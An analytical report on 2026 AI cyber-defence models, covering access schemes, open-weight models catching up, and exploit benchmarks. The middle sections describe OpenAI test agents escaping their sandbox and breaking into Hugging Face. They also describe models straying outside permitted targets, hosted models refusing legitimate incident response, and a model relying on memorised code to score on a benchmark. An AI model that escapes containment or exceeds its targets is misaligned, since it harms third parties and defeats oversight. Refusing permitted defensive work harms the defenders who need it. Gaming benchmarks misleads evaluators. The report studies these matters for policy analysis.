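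The need for expertise held back unskilled attackers as well as small defenders, which supported the case for restriction. Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido told Nolan that smaller models might match Mythos when skilled people used them, but that Mythos made sophisticated attacks easier for people without much skill. Less expertise now seems to be needed. In August PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, described how the company Winfunc was removing parts of its harness because current models no longer needed detailed instructions. The harness still assigned jobs and checked findings, but the model increasingly worked out on its own whether an attacker could reach a flaw. This could help small defenders without a security team, but also attackers who lack the skill to build a harness.

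## April to November 2026: verified access and the Hugging Face breach

A week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI proposed sharing such models through a form of verified access it had been piloting since February. OpenAI would check who applicants are and what they do with a model, rather than picking organisations itself, and would admit many more applicants.

### Checking people instead of picking them

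OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for security work at the time. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, and it also ran classifiers, automated filters that look for signs of suspicious activity. It admitted that such restrictions had long hindered honest work.

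Under the pilot, individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals. Researchers and teams who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Verified users still could not use the models to steal data, make or spread malware, or test systems destructively or without permission. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. It expected other developers to offer many cyber-capable models soon, some with open weights, and wanted defenders to have its best tools before then. Anthropic made the same head-start argument in April, but the two companies reached different conclusions about how many defenders to include.

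On 14 April OpenAI announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that the company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

"Practical" and "appropriate" are separate claims, and the first is easier to defend because nobody can review hundreds of thousands of organisations by hand. Anyone who tried would start with the famous ones, so the workstation maker in the image-library example would wait a long time for an invitation. It could pass an automated identity check in an afternoon. OpenAI wanted to use clear, objective criteria, including identity checks like those banks run on new customers, and to automate more of the process over time.

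The claim about what is appropriate is weaker, because OpenAI still writes the criteria and sets how much access each kind of user gets, so it decides who gets to defend themselves. A published rule is better than a private list, since applicants can at least see how to qualify.

OpenAI also kept its most permissive models out of the general scheme. With the April expansion it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Only users in the highest tiers could use it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) then announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version and described the wider programme of security tools and partnerships that Trusted Access became part of. According to CyberMaterial, about 30 partners could use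 the full version in June.

| Model | Released | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | 7 May | A small set of highly verified defenders |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | 22 June | About 30 partners |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | Approved users of the Daybreak Red tier |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Some users of Daybreak Red |

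In late June, OpenAI's most permissive cyber model had fewer holders than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had by then given to about 200 organisations. This comparison slightly overstates Anthropic's openness relative to OpenAI's, because OpenAI also sold the ordinary GPT-5.5 to everyone and relaxed its filters for verified users. Still, the two companies differed less over their riskiest models than the April announcements suggested. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the policy more exactly than the April slogan did, saying that defenders should get the capability broadly but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

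### What the checks can tell OpenAI

OpenAI relies on identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Each control compensates for weaknesses in the others.

An identity check ties an account to a real person or firm. It deters criminals who don't want to be identified, and it makes a ban harder to evade, because a banned user can't simply open another account. But OpenAI learns almost nothing from the check about what the person intends, so a dishonest employee of a respectable security firm would pass.

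When a tester asks for help breaking into a hospital's network, OpenAI usually cannot tell whether the hospital hired him, so it requires him to attest in a legal document that his work is authorised. Because a tester can lie, the attestation is useful mostly after something has gone wrong, when OpenAI wants to remove a user or hold him responsible.

Verified accounts are also worth stealing, because a thief can use the model under a trusted user's name. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* reports that OpenAI required approved users to adopt phishing-resistant login methods from 1 June. From 1 September, individual members also needed a hardware security key, a small device the owner must have at hand to log in.

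Monitoring checks what people actually do with a model, and it works only if OpenAI can see their requests. OpenAI therefore warned in April that it might restrict the permissive models for customers who want it to keep no record of their prompts, and for people who reach the models through another company's platform. Its action plan that month listed "democratizing cyber defense" and "preserving visibility and control in deployment" among its five pillars. These aims conflict when a defender has secrets to protect, because a bank with unpublished source code or a company dealing with a break-in has good reason to want no record kept on someone else's servers.

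It is hard to judge how well the controls work together, because OpenAI's announcements in February, April and August include no figures for applicants turned away or verified users caught misusing a model. The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview in April gained access through a supplier, when only about 50 organisations were approved to use it. A programme with thousands of members gives an intruder many more accounts to try, though most of them would provide a less permissive model.

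### A break-in and a refusal

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network over a weekend. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real alarms from routine noise, spotted the intrusion. The attacker had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and digital keys that services use to identify themselves. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site. It fixed the security flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

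The team then had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, including some activity meant only to mislead. Reading the log by hand would usually take days, so the team turned to leading closed models through their developers' services. It had to include real attack commands and exploits in its requests, and the providers' filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

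The team switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Within hours, they had used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Running the model in-house also meant they didn't have to send an outside provider another copy of the stolen credentials referenced in the logs.

Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it. It guessed that the attacker had used either a closed model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without any, and said that in either case no usage policy had bound the attacker. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the incident had happened during one of its model evaluations. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check what the agents had done, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how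 they had behaved.

The attacker was therefore neither a criminal with a downloaded model nor a customer who had got past an identity check. Partner access and verified access screen the people to whom a developer gives its model, but not the developer itself, which always has the model first and often runs it with the fewest restrictions. Giving the model to fewer outsiders does not remove the risk from the developer's own use of it.

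### What one refusal proves

According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model attracted even more attention than the attack. It gave advocates of open models a strong example. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, discussed it in *When guardrails go wrong*, pointing to both the refusal and the benefit of keeping sensitive logs away from a third party.

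The case deserves some of that attention because a well-known company was investigating a real break-in, and the blocked work had no offensive purpose. Earlier complaints about over-cautious models mostly concerned research, where a refusal delays work by an afternoon. If safeguards can stop Hugging Face from reading its own logs, they can presumably also stop a hospital or a water company, which is less likely to have an alternative ready.

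But the case is weaker evidence for publishing weights than people have taken it to be. Hugging Face needed a model to read logs, which is a different task from building exploits. An open-weight model that analysed attacks well but wrote exploits badly would have served it just as well, so its experience gives little reason to publish a model that does both well. The two abilities may be inseparable, since Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview's exploit-writing came from general progress in coding and reasoning. If so, publishing a model that is useful for analysis also helps attackers write exploits, and someone has to weigh the benefit against the harm. A single successful investigation can't settle that, because it doesn't show what attackers do with the same model.

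Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has suitable hardware and staff who run large models professionally. Under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a small firm without that equipment would be helpless, and another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four small desktop machines. That may be true, but a firm that has never set up such a model will not want to learn how during a break-in. Hugging Face did not report how long the refusals delayed its work, or compare GLM-5.2's analysis with what a closed model would have produced if it had not refused.

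Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion than its supporters did. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to vet it before an incident. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The advice is sensible, and defenders can follow it with models that are already public, regardless of how future models are released.

### Would verification have helped?

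If Hugging Face had passed a provider's checks beforehand, it would probably have avoided the refusal. The company was easy to identify, it owned the systems under attack, and its reason for handling exploits was obvious. It said the providers' guardrails had blocked its requests, and verified access exists largely to relax such guardrails. OpenAI's April post listed security education, defensive programming and vulnerability research as work its programme would make easier. The August version added incident response and malware analysis, which is almost exactly what Hugging Face was trying to do.

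The approval would have had to come from the right company and be in place before the weekend of the attack. Verification by OpenAI does not carry over to Claude. A defender who wants a backup model has to apply to each provider, keep each account secure and hope that no provider changes its rules before the backup is needed. Providers could fix some of this by recognising one another's checks or by opening an emergency line for companies under attack, although attackers would try to use that line too.

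Verification would not have solved the problem of the credentials. A provider that relaxes its filters for trusted users will want to monitor them more closely, so a verified Hugging Face might have had to let the provider inspect the logs it submitted. If the team had been a verified OpenAI customer, it would also have sent the evidence of the attack to the company whose agents had carried it out, before either company had publicly disclosed the agents' role.

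The two approaches therefore conflict less than they seemed to in the July argument, and a well-prepared defender would arrange both. A hosted model with prior approval suits a company that lacks hardware and can accept a provider seeing its data. If a company has secrets in its logs or can't risk losing access during an investigation, a model on its own machines is a better fit.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

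On 10 August OpenAI reorganised its programme into two tiers, which it describes in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). By then, leading models were frequently refusing requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Two separate safeguards can stop a request to an OpenAI model. Filters around the model screen inputs and outputs, and the model itself is trained to decline certain requests, which it does even without the filters. Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time, without the outer filters. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to refuse fewer requests and do better at some specialised tasks.

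OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, covering such things as chains of exploits, ways round a login and ways for an ordinary user to gain an administrator's powers. It counted how often each model went along with the request:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
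| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Out of a thousand such requests, an ordinary customer would get help with 15, a Blue user with 20 and a Red user of the new model with 950. Admission to Blue therefore changes almost nothing for this kind of work. Blue removes the outer filters but leaves the model's own training as it is. Removing the filters raised the rate of help by only half a percentage point, so nearly all of the refusals must come from the training.

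One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a program that gets past the protection on secrets stored on a Mac and reads the browser's login cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without the filters, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber. A professional tester might use such a program to show a client what malware on one employee's laptop could take, but a thief could use it to break into accounts. In May, OpenAI had said it would keep blocking credential theft even for verified users. Red users can now get the program, and OpenAI relies on their identity, attestation and monitored accounts to prevent them from using it to steal.

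OpenAI based the test behind the 2 per cent figure on the requests that its models are most likely to refuse, so the figure doesn't measure how useful Blue is in general. OpenAI recommends Blue for other tasks, such as finding flaws, reviewing code, checking patches and investigating incidents, but gave no comparable figure for those. Blue should make possible tasks like Hugging Face's log analysis, which filters had blocked.

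Blue also does not prevent all exploit-building. GPT-5.6 Sol on Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard step limit on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. It also wrote fuller vulnerability reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on an easier exploit test and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. The general model evidently has much of the skill already, and a user's access to it depends on whether the request resembles something the model has learned to refuse.

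For the workstation maker in the image-library example, Blue would be better than waiting for a public notice. The maker's engineers could search their old copy of the library, find the flaw and check a repair. They might also get a small demonstration that the flaw is real. They would probably have more trouble getting a chain of exploits that breaks into a workstation on a hospital network and then takes full control of it. But they may need such a chain to persuade their managers to interrupt other work, or hospitals to take scanners out of service for an update.

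The company could apply for Red, which OpenAI offers to teams whose authorised work includes exploit development and advanced research. It could also hire someone who has it. OpenAI now lets firms such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build the models into security products and use them in work for clients. A small manufacturer may well prefer to hire, because it gets the expertise along with the model. This option doesn't help an independent researcher who already has the expertise and has no budget for consultants.

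After the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had played no part in the attack. It acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks of misuse and of misalignment, meaning that a model may pursue something its user never asked for. It urged customers to keep the agents in isolated environments, away from the open internet and sensitive systems, to state which targets are allowed, and to use an automatic review that can block destructive actions. Checking users is only part of what the Red tier requires, because an agent can stray from its task and cause a break-in even when its verified user means well.

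### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November, OpenAI released its next specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its flagship GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model was trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set" while it looks for exploitable flaws. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability Critical, one level above the High rating of GPT-5.6-Cyber. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because it might greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands.

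GPT-6 Cyber is better than Astra at most security tasks and much more willing to do them. Both models have a Critical rating, according to kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*, but OpenAI had already released Astra more widely, so the rating alone does not explain the restriction on GPT-6 Cyber.

The Linux results give the best idea of what GPT-6 Cyber can do. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026) describes a five-stage harness that looked for flaws, tested them on running systems, judged whether an attacker could exploit them, wrote patches, and passed the results to people for review. It produced 2,308 candidates and reproduced 1,724 of them. It also built 1,169 exploits that gave an attacker full control of the machine. After OpenAI removed duplicates, these came to 948 distinct vulnerabilities. OpenAI said at least ten of the exploitation techniques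 were new.

The search used about $1.2 million in computing credits, or roughly $1,270 for each exploitable vulnerability, not counting the reviewers' time. That is a small sum for a government or a large criminal group. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol produced exploits for only 166 vulnerabilities under comparable conditions. If the conditions were comparable, the newer model accounts for a more than fivefold gain, which is evidence against the view from the spring that a good harness matters more than the model. However, outsiders have not repeated the experiment, and 360 of the 948 vulnerabilities were already known.

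Accounts of the repairs conflict. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying the trade publication CyberScoop, states that the software's owners had patched everything. International Business Times reports that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings to the Linux maintainers, with proposed patches, and Mynavi News adds that OpenAI would report the rest in stages. The second account is much more believable, given how long maintainers took with Anthropic's reports. It is also a decent argument for delaying the model's wide release, since anyone with GPT-6 Cyber and enough money could look for the flaws that OpenAI has not yet reported.

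The work on Firefox went faster. OpenAI's researchers found 81 unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity, and showed that 30 known ones were more serious than people had thought. Mozilla has already shipped fixes for many of them. As in the spring, a company repairing its own product could act quickly on a large batch of reports.

Mozilla was also among the first users of the model, along with Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. All three had already had early access to Mythos Preview. The companies behind the two models have different philosophies of access, but both began with large, well-staffed organisations, presumably because those are the easiest to check and the quickest to make use of a new model. As a result, the same few firms get early access repeatedly while others are still waiting for it.

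OpenAI backed a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential-service providers with limited resources, and formed a partnership with Dragos, a firm that protects industrial equipment. One of its researchers told reporters that the company was using a significant amount of its computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source software for free.

The July breach shaped the new model's training and safeguards. OpenAI tested the model in a simulation of the Hugging Face incident and reports that, without special safety instructions, it strayed outside its permitted targets in 0.07 per cent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, it never did so. These results come from OpenAI's own test, and a model trained on a simulation of one incident may do less well in an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also accepts programmatic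 requests only from approved networks by default, monitors for signs that the model is exceeding its limits, and restricts requests that could badly damage essential services. Customers can still keep their work out of OpenAI's training data.

Access widened somewhat with the launch. Mondo's *OpenAI stvorio AI čudovište* reports that OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers and offered GPT-6 Astra through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers. On 9 November only some Red customers had GPT-6 Cyber, but OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks.

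Some security researchers told TechCrunch, in comments relayed by The Vanguard USA, that the limits on Blue access put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own tests support this complaint. On RemoteExploitBench, a model has to build working exploits for known flaws in widely used business software, such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, in a controlled environment. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused all of them.

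Those tasks resemble ordinary defensive work. A company that runs GitLab may learn of a dozen published flaws in a month and want to know which ones an attacker could use against its server before it decides what to update right away. The company owns the server and has permission to test it, and the flaws are already public. A criminal can try an open-weight model on the same question without anyone's approval. The company can use that model too, as Hugging Face did in July, but then OpenAI's verification hasn't helped with the task, and the company is working with the same tool as the attacker instead of a better one.

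## July to November 2026: open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models, which that company and the attacker would both use without a provider monitoring them, improved a great deal over the summer. Until then, they were much less capable than Mythos Preview, and the argument for a head start depended on how long that gap would last.

### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, testers usually give an open-weight model the same tasks as a series of closed ones, find the closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two releases. AISI did this for two models from Chinese developers, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as exploiting a flaw or working out what a compiled program does. A technical person who knew little about security could do 18 of them, and 8 required an expert with at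 least 10 years' experience. AISI also used simulated networks, including the 32-step company network from its tests of Mythos Preview.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as two closed models from four months earlier, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. On the company network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has fewer networks than short tasks and because it can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then got stuck. It may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

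Who gains from an open-weight model depends on which of these abilities it has. Skilled criminals can plan a break-in themselves and use the model for single steps, so for them the lag was about four months. People who needed the model to carry out the whole attack had to wait longer.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a more elaborate method. CAISI combines results from several benchmarks into one score per model, using a technique from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together. A gap of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves it about 91 per cent of the time (10 to 1), and a model 120 points higher about two thirds of the time (2 to 1). CAISI plots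 these scores against release dates to see how far an open-weight model is behind the best American models, both in cyber skills alone and in all abilities together. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the overall figure for DeepSeek's model.

| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
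| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Company network (AISI) | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | All abilities (Digital Watch) | | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Company network (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
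| GLM-5.2 | All abilities (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

AISI's range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model. On the network, DeepSeek's model did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new. Both open-weight models were also closer to the frontier on short cyber tasks than in general ability, which is evidence against the hope that dangerous skills would be the last to spread.

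Lower prices shortened the open-weight models' effective lag a little further, because an attacker with a fixed budget can partly make up for a less skilled model by running it more times. A full run on the company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

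A lag measured in months can still mean a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply. CAISI used ExploitBench, which awards credit for each stage of exploiting 41 known Chrome flaws. GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the credit and Mythos Preview 57 per cent. AISI warned that its own figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models had made in April.

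In July, Moonshot AI, a Chinese rival of Z.ai, released Kimi K3, which still trailed the best closed models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the company network, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it took over the whole network once in ten attempts. It never reached the last stage of an exploit, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 Chrome flaws, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

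### Z.ai holds back its weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, and customers could use it through Z.ai's own service. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

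The model was a surprise partly because Z.ai had not built it from scratch. According to Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from further training, during which cyber skills grew faster than the company expected. Accounts differ on how deliberate this was. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* says that Z.ai did not train it as a dedicated security model, while Axios says the company had it practise cyber tasks to get better at finding flaws. Both could be true if the practice worked better than planned. It would be useful to know how much the practice contributed, because a developer can leave out cyber exercises, but if the skill comes with good coding, anyone who publishes a strong enough coding model will publish the skill too.

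Z.ai had also been looking for flaws itself. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company claimed to have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, of which 53 were public when it made the announcement. Most of the rest were still secret so that maintainers could fix them. Z.ai offered to scan maintainers' code and described the release as an "open shield" for defenders. But the model it was about to publish had presumably helped find more than 2,300 undisclosed flaws, and anyone who downloaded it could look for the same ones.

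The weights appeared on 25 August, three days early. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence lets people use, change, share and sell the model largely as they like. The one added condition applies to companies that sell direct access to the model and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $10 billion. They must first pass a security review whose scope Z.ai decides. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has no such condition, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model.

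A licence condition for very large cloud companies does nothing to stop a ransomware gang, and the delay only gave defenders two weeks' warning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their riskiest models. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once they had the weights.

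People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but they may not need to. CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but complied with all ten exploit-building tasks that had no stated malicious purpose.

### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3 in September. In *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Kumari (2026) reports that the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 also took full control of a program's next steps in four of 100 tasks from an Anthropic benchmark, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

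Z.ai gave the same model 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, much higher than 50 in 410 (about 12 per cent). The higher figure presumably includes credit for partial exploits, as CAISI's figures do. CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57 per cent. The test set-ups differed, but both ways of counting put the two models close together.

Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 on real software. In one session, the model found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a web page. The researchers gave the smaller Flash model public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and it combined the flaws into an exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and it cost $20.40.

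Anthropic has an interest in how people read these results, because it sells closed models and had spent five months arguing that such abilities were too dangerous to release widely. A free model with the same abilities would compete with its products as well as pose a danger. Lawfare relays a claim from a source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. But Anthropic was also telling customers that a free model had nearly matched one it charged a great deal for, so it also had a reason not to exaggerate.

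Other evaluators found much the same on exploits but were less impressed by the rest of GLM-5.3's performance. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks to date and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks modelled on real incidents. It completed three at least once, more than any previous open-weight model, and refused none. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models of April, but by August those models had successors.

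Irregular also found a problem that affects many of the scores for finding flaws. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot the change without understanding why it is dangerous. The model often reproduced memorised code even when Irregular told it not to. Closed models have memorised code too, so this doesn't overturn the ranking. But Z.ai's best result, 84.5 per cent on the benchmark CyberGym, was for finding known flaws, and although Z.ai cut off the model's access to the web, that doesn't remove what it learned in training. The exploit results are better evidence, since in those tests the model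 is given the flaw at the start and has to build a working exploit.

### A head start of 140 days

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 140 days later, on 25 August. If the two models are about equal at building exploits, restricting Mythos Preview gave Anthropic's launch partners a 140-day head start over attackers who use open weights.

The roughly 150 organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had 84 days, less than one 90-day disclosure period. The suspension in June shortened that time for some of them. Everyone outside the programme had to rely on repairs made by others.

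Suppose a partner found a serious flaw in an open-source project on the first day and reported it at once. If the repair took two weeks, the average Anthropic gave, the fix appeared on 21 April and users had 126 days to install it before the weights came out, which is comfortable for anyone who updates regularly. If the maintainers took the full 90 days, the fix appeared on 6 July and users had 50 days. A flaw found after 27 May could still have been secret and unfixed when the weights came out.

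Even in the good case, the hospital workstations from the image-library example would have been patched too late. The volunteers publish their fix on 21 April, and the workstation maker's update arrives five months later, on 21 September. By then, anyone has been able to run GLM-5.3 against the old version for 27 days. Most open-source projects were slower than these volunteers. By early November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

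The 140 days could be too short or too long. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, which would put it level with closed models from early in the year, before Mythos Preview. If so, defenders still had some of their head start in August. The official American estimate of about four months is close to 140 days. The figure could be too long because attackers could try GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's hosted service from 14 August, though with the company's safeguards in place.

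Some defenders still had an advantage after 25 August. Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models by then, and anyone who could use them was ahead, at least for flaws that GLM-5.3 can't find or exploit. So a developer that keeps its newest model restricted can give its partners a new lead of a few months each time. That lead helps with new flaws, but less with old software that nobody has updated since the last lead ran out.

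### Six releases of Firefox

In June, Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and it turned eight of them into working exploits. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for Windows, whose source code is not public. At the time, few people outside Glasswing could use the model. The Firefox study by Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI shows what an attacker could do with open weights four months later.

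They gave GLM-5.3 the details of a particular Firefox release and access to the changes that Mozilla had since made in its public code. iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the model picked out the security fixes, chose flaws it could use, and combined them into an attack that got past the browser's layers of protection and read a file from the computer of anyone who opened a web page. The six releases came out between 17 September and 26 October, roughly one a week, and each $1,000 attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. An attacker who began when a fix appeared in public could therefore often have finished before users received it.

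The attack also needed an unpublished flaw to escape Firefox's sandbox, the walled-off process in which the browser runs web pages, and iXBT reports that the model rediscovered this flaw each time. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. The episode is awkward for both sides. An open-weight model found and used a zero-day in one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, as supporters of restriction had feared. But Mozilla had used Mythos Preview and OpenAI's models to fix hundreds of flaws without fixing this one, and learned of it from a small outside group using a model that anyone can download.

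The failed attempts on Chrome cost about $100,000. Anthropic's Chrome exploit cost $20, but Anthropic gave the model two publicly known flaws to start from, while the Epoch AI group tried to break current releases. iXBT says a better model might succeed where GLM-5.3 failed. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* cautions that the researchers worked in a specially prepared environment with preset conditions, and that not every user could repeat the attack. Lambert points out that a real attacker would also have to get people to visit the page.

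Limiting who may use Mythos Preview therefore no longer makes much difference to the patch gap. Browser makers can shorten the gap by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them. According to iXBT, the Epoch AI researchers also advise them not to fix several flaws at once if an attacker could chain those flaws together.

### Black October

October brought the kind of trouble one would expect if open weights had put Mythos Preview's abilities in everyone's hands at the end of August. A run of disclosures that people called "Black October" included critical vulnerabilities in GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage their code, and one known as PHP2Shell. In a 30 October post that gathers much of this, Lambert also mentions a rise in reported break-ins, a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were strained, and a major security incident at Binance, a cryptocurrency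 exchange.

These are different kinds of event and don't add up to a single disaster. Defenders usually find and report the flaws that are disclosed. A surge of disclosures means that many people are searching with good tools, and each disclosure brings a repair closer but also shows attackers where to look. Under the 90-day convention, finders could have discovered many of the flaws disclosed in October as early as July, before anyone had GLM-5.3's weights. By then hundreds of organisations had access to restricted models, and Anthropic and others held many unpublished findings. At least some of the surge probably comes from the head start that restricted access gave defenders, which is working as planned, though late.

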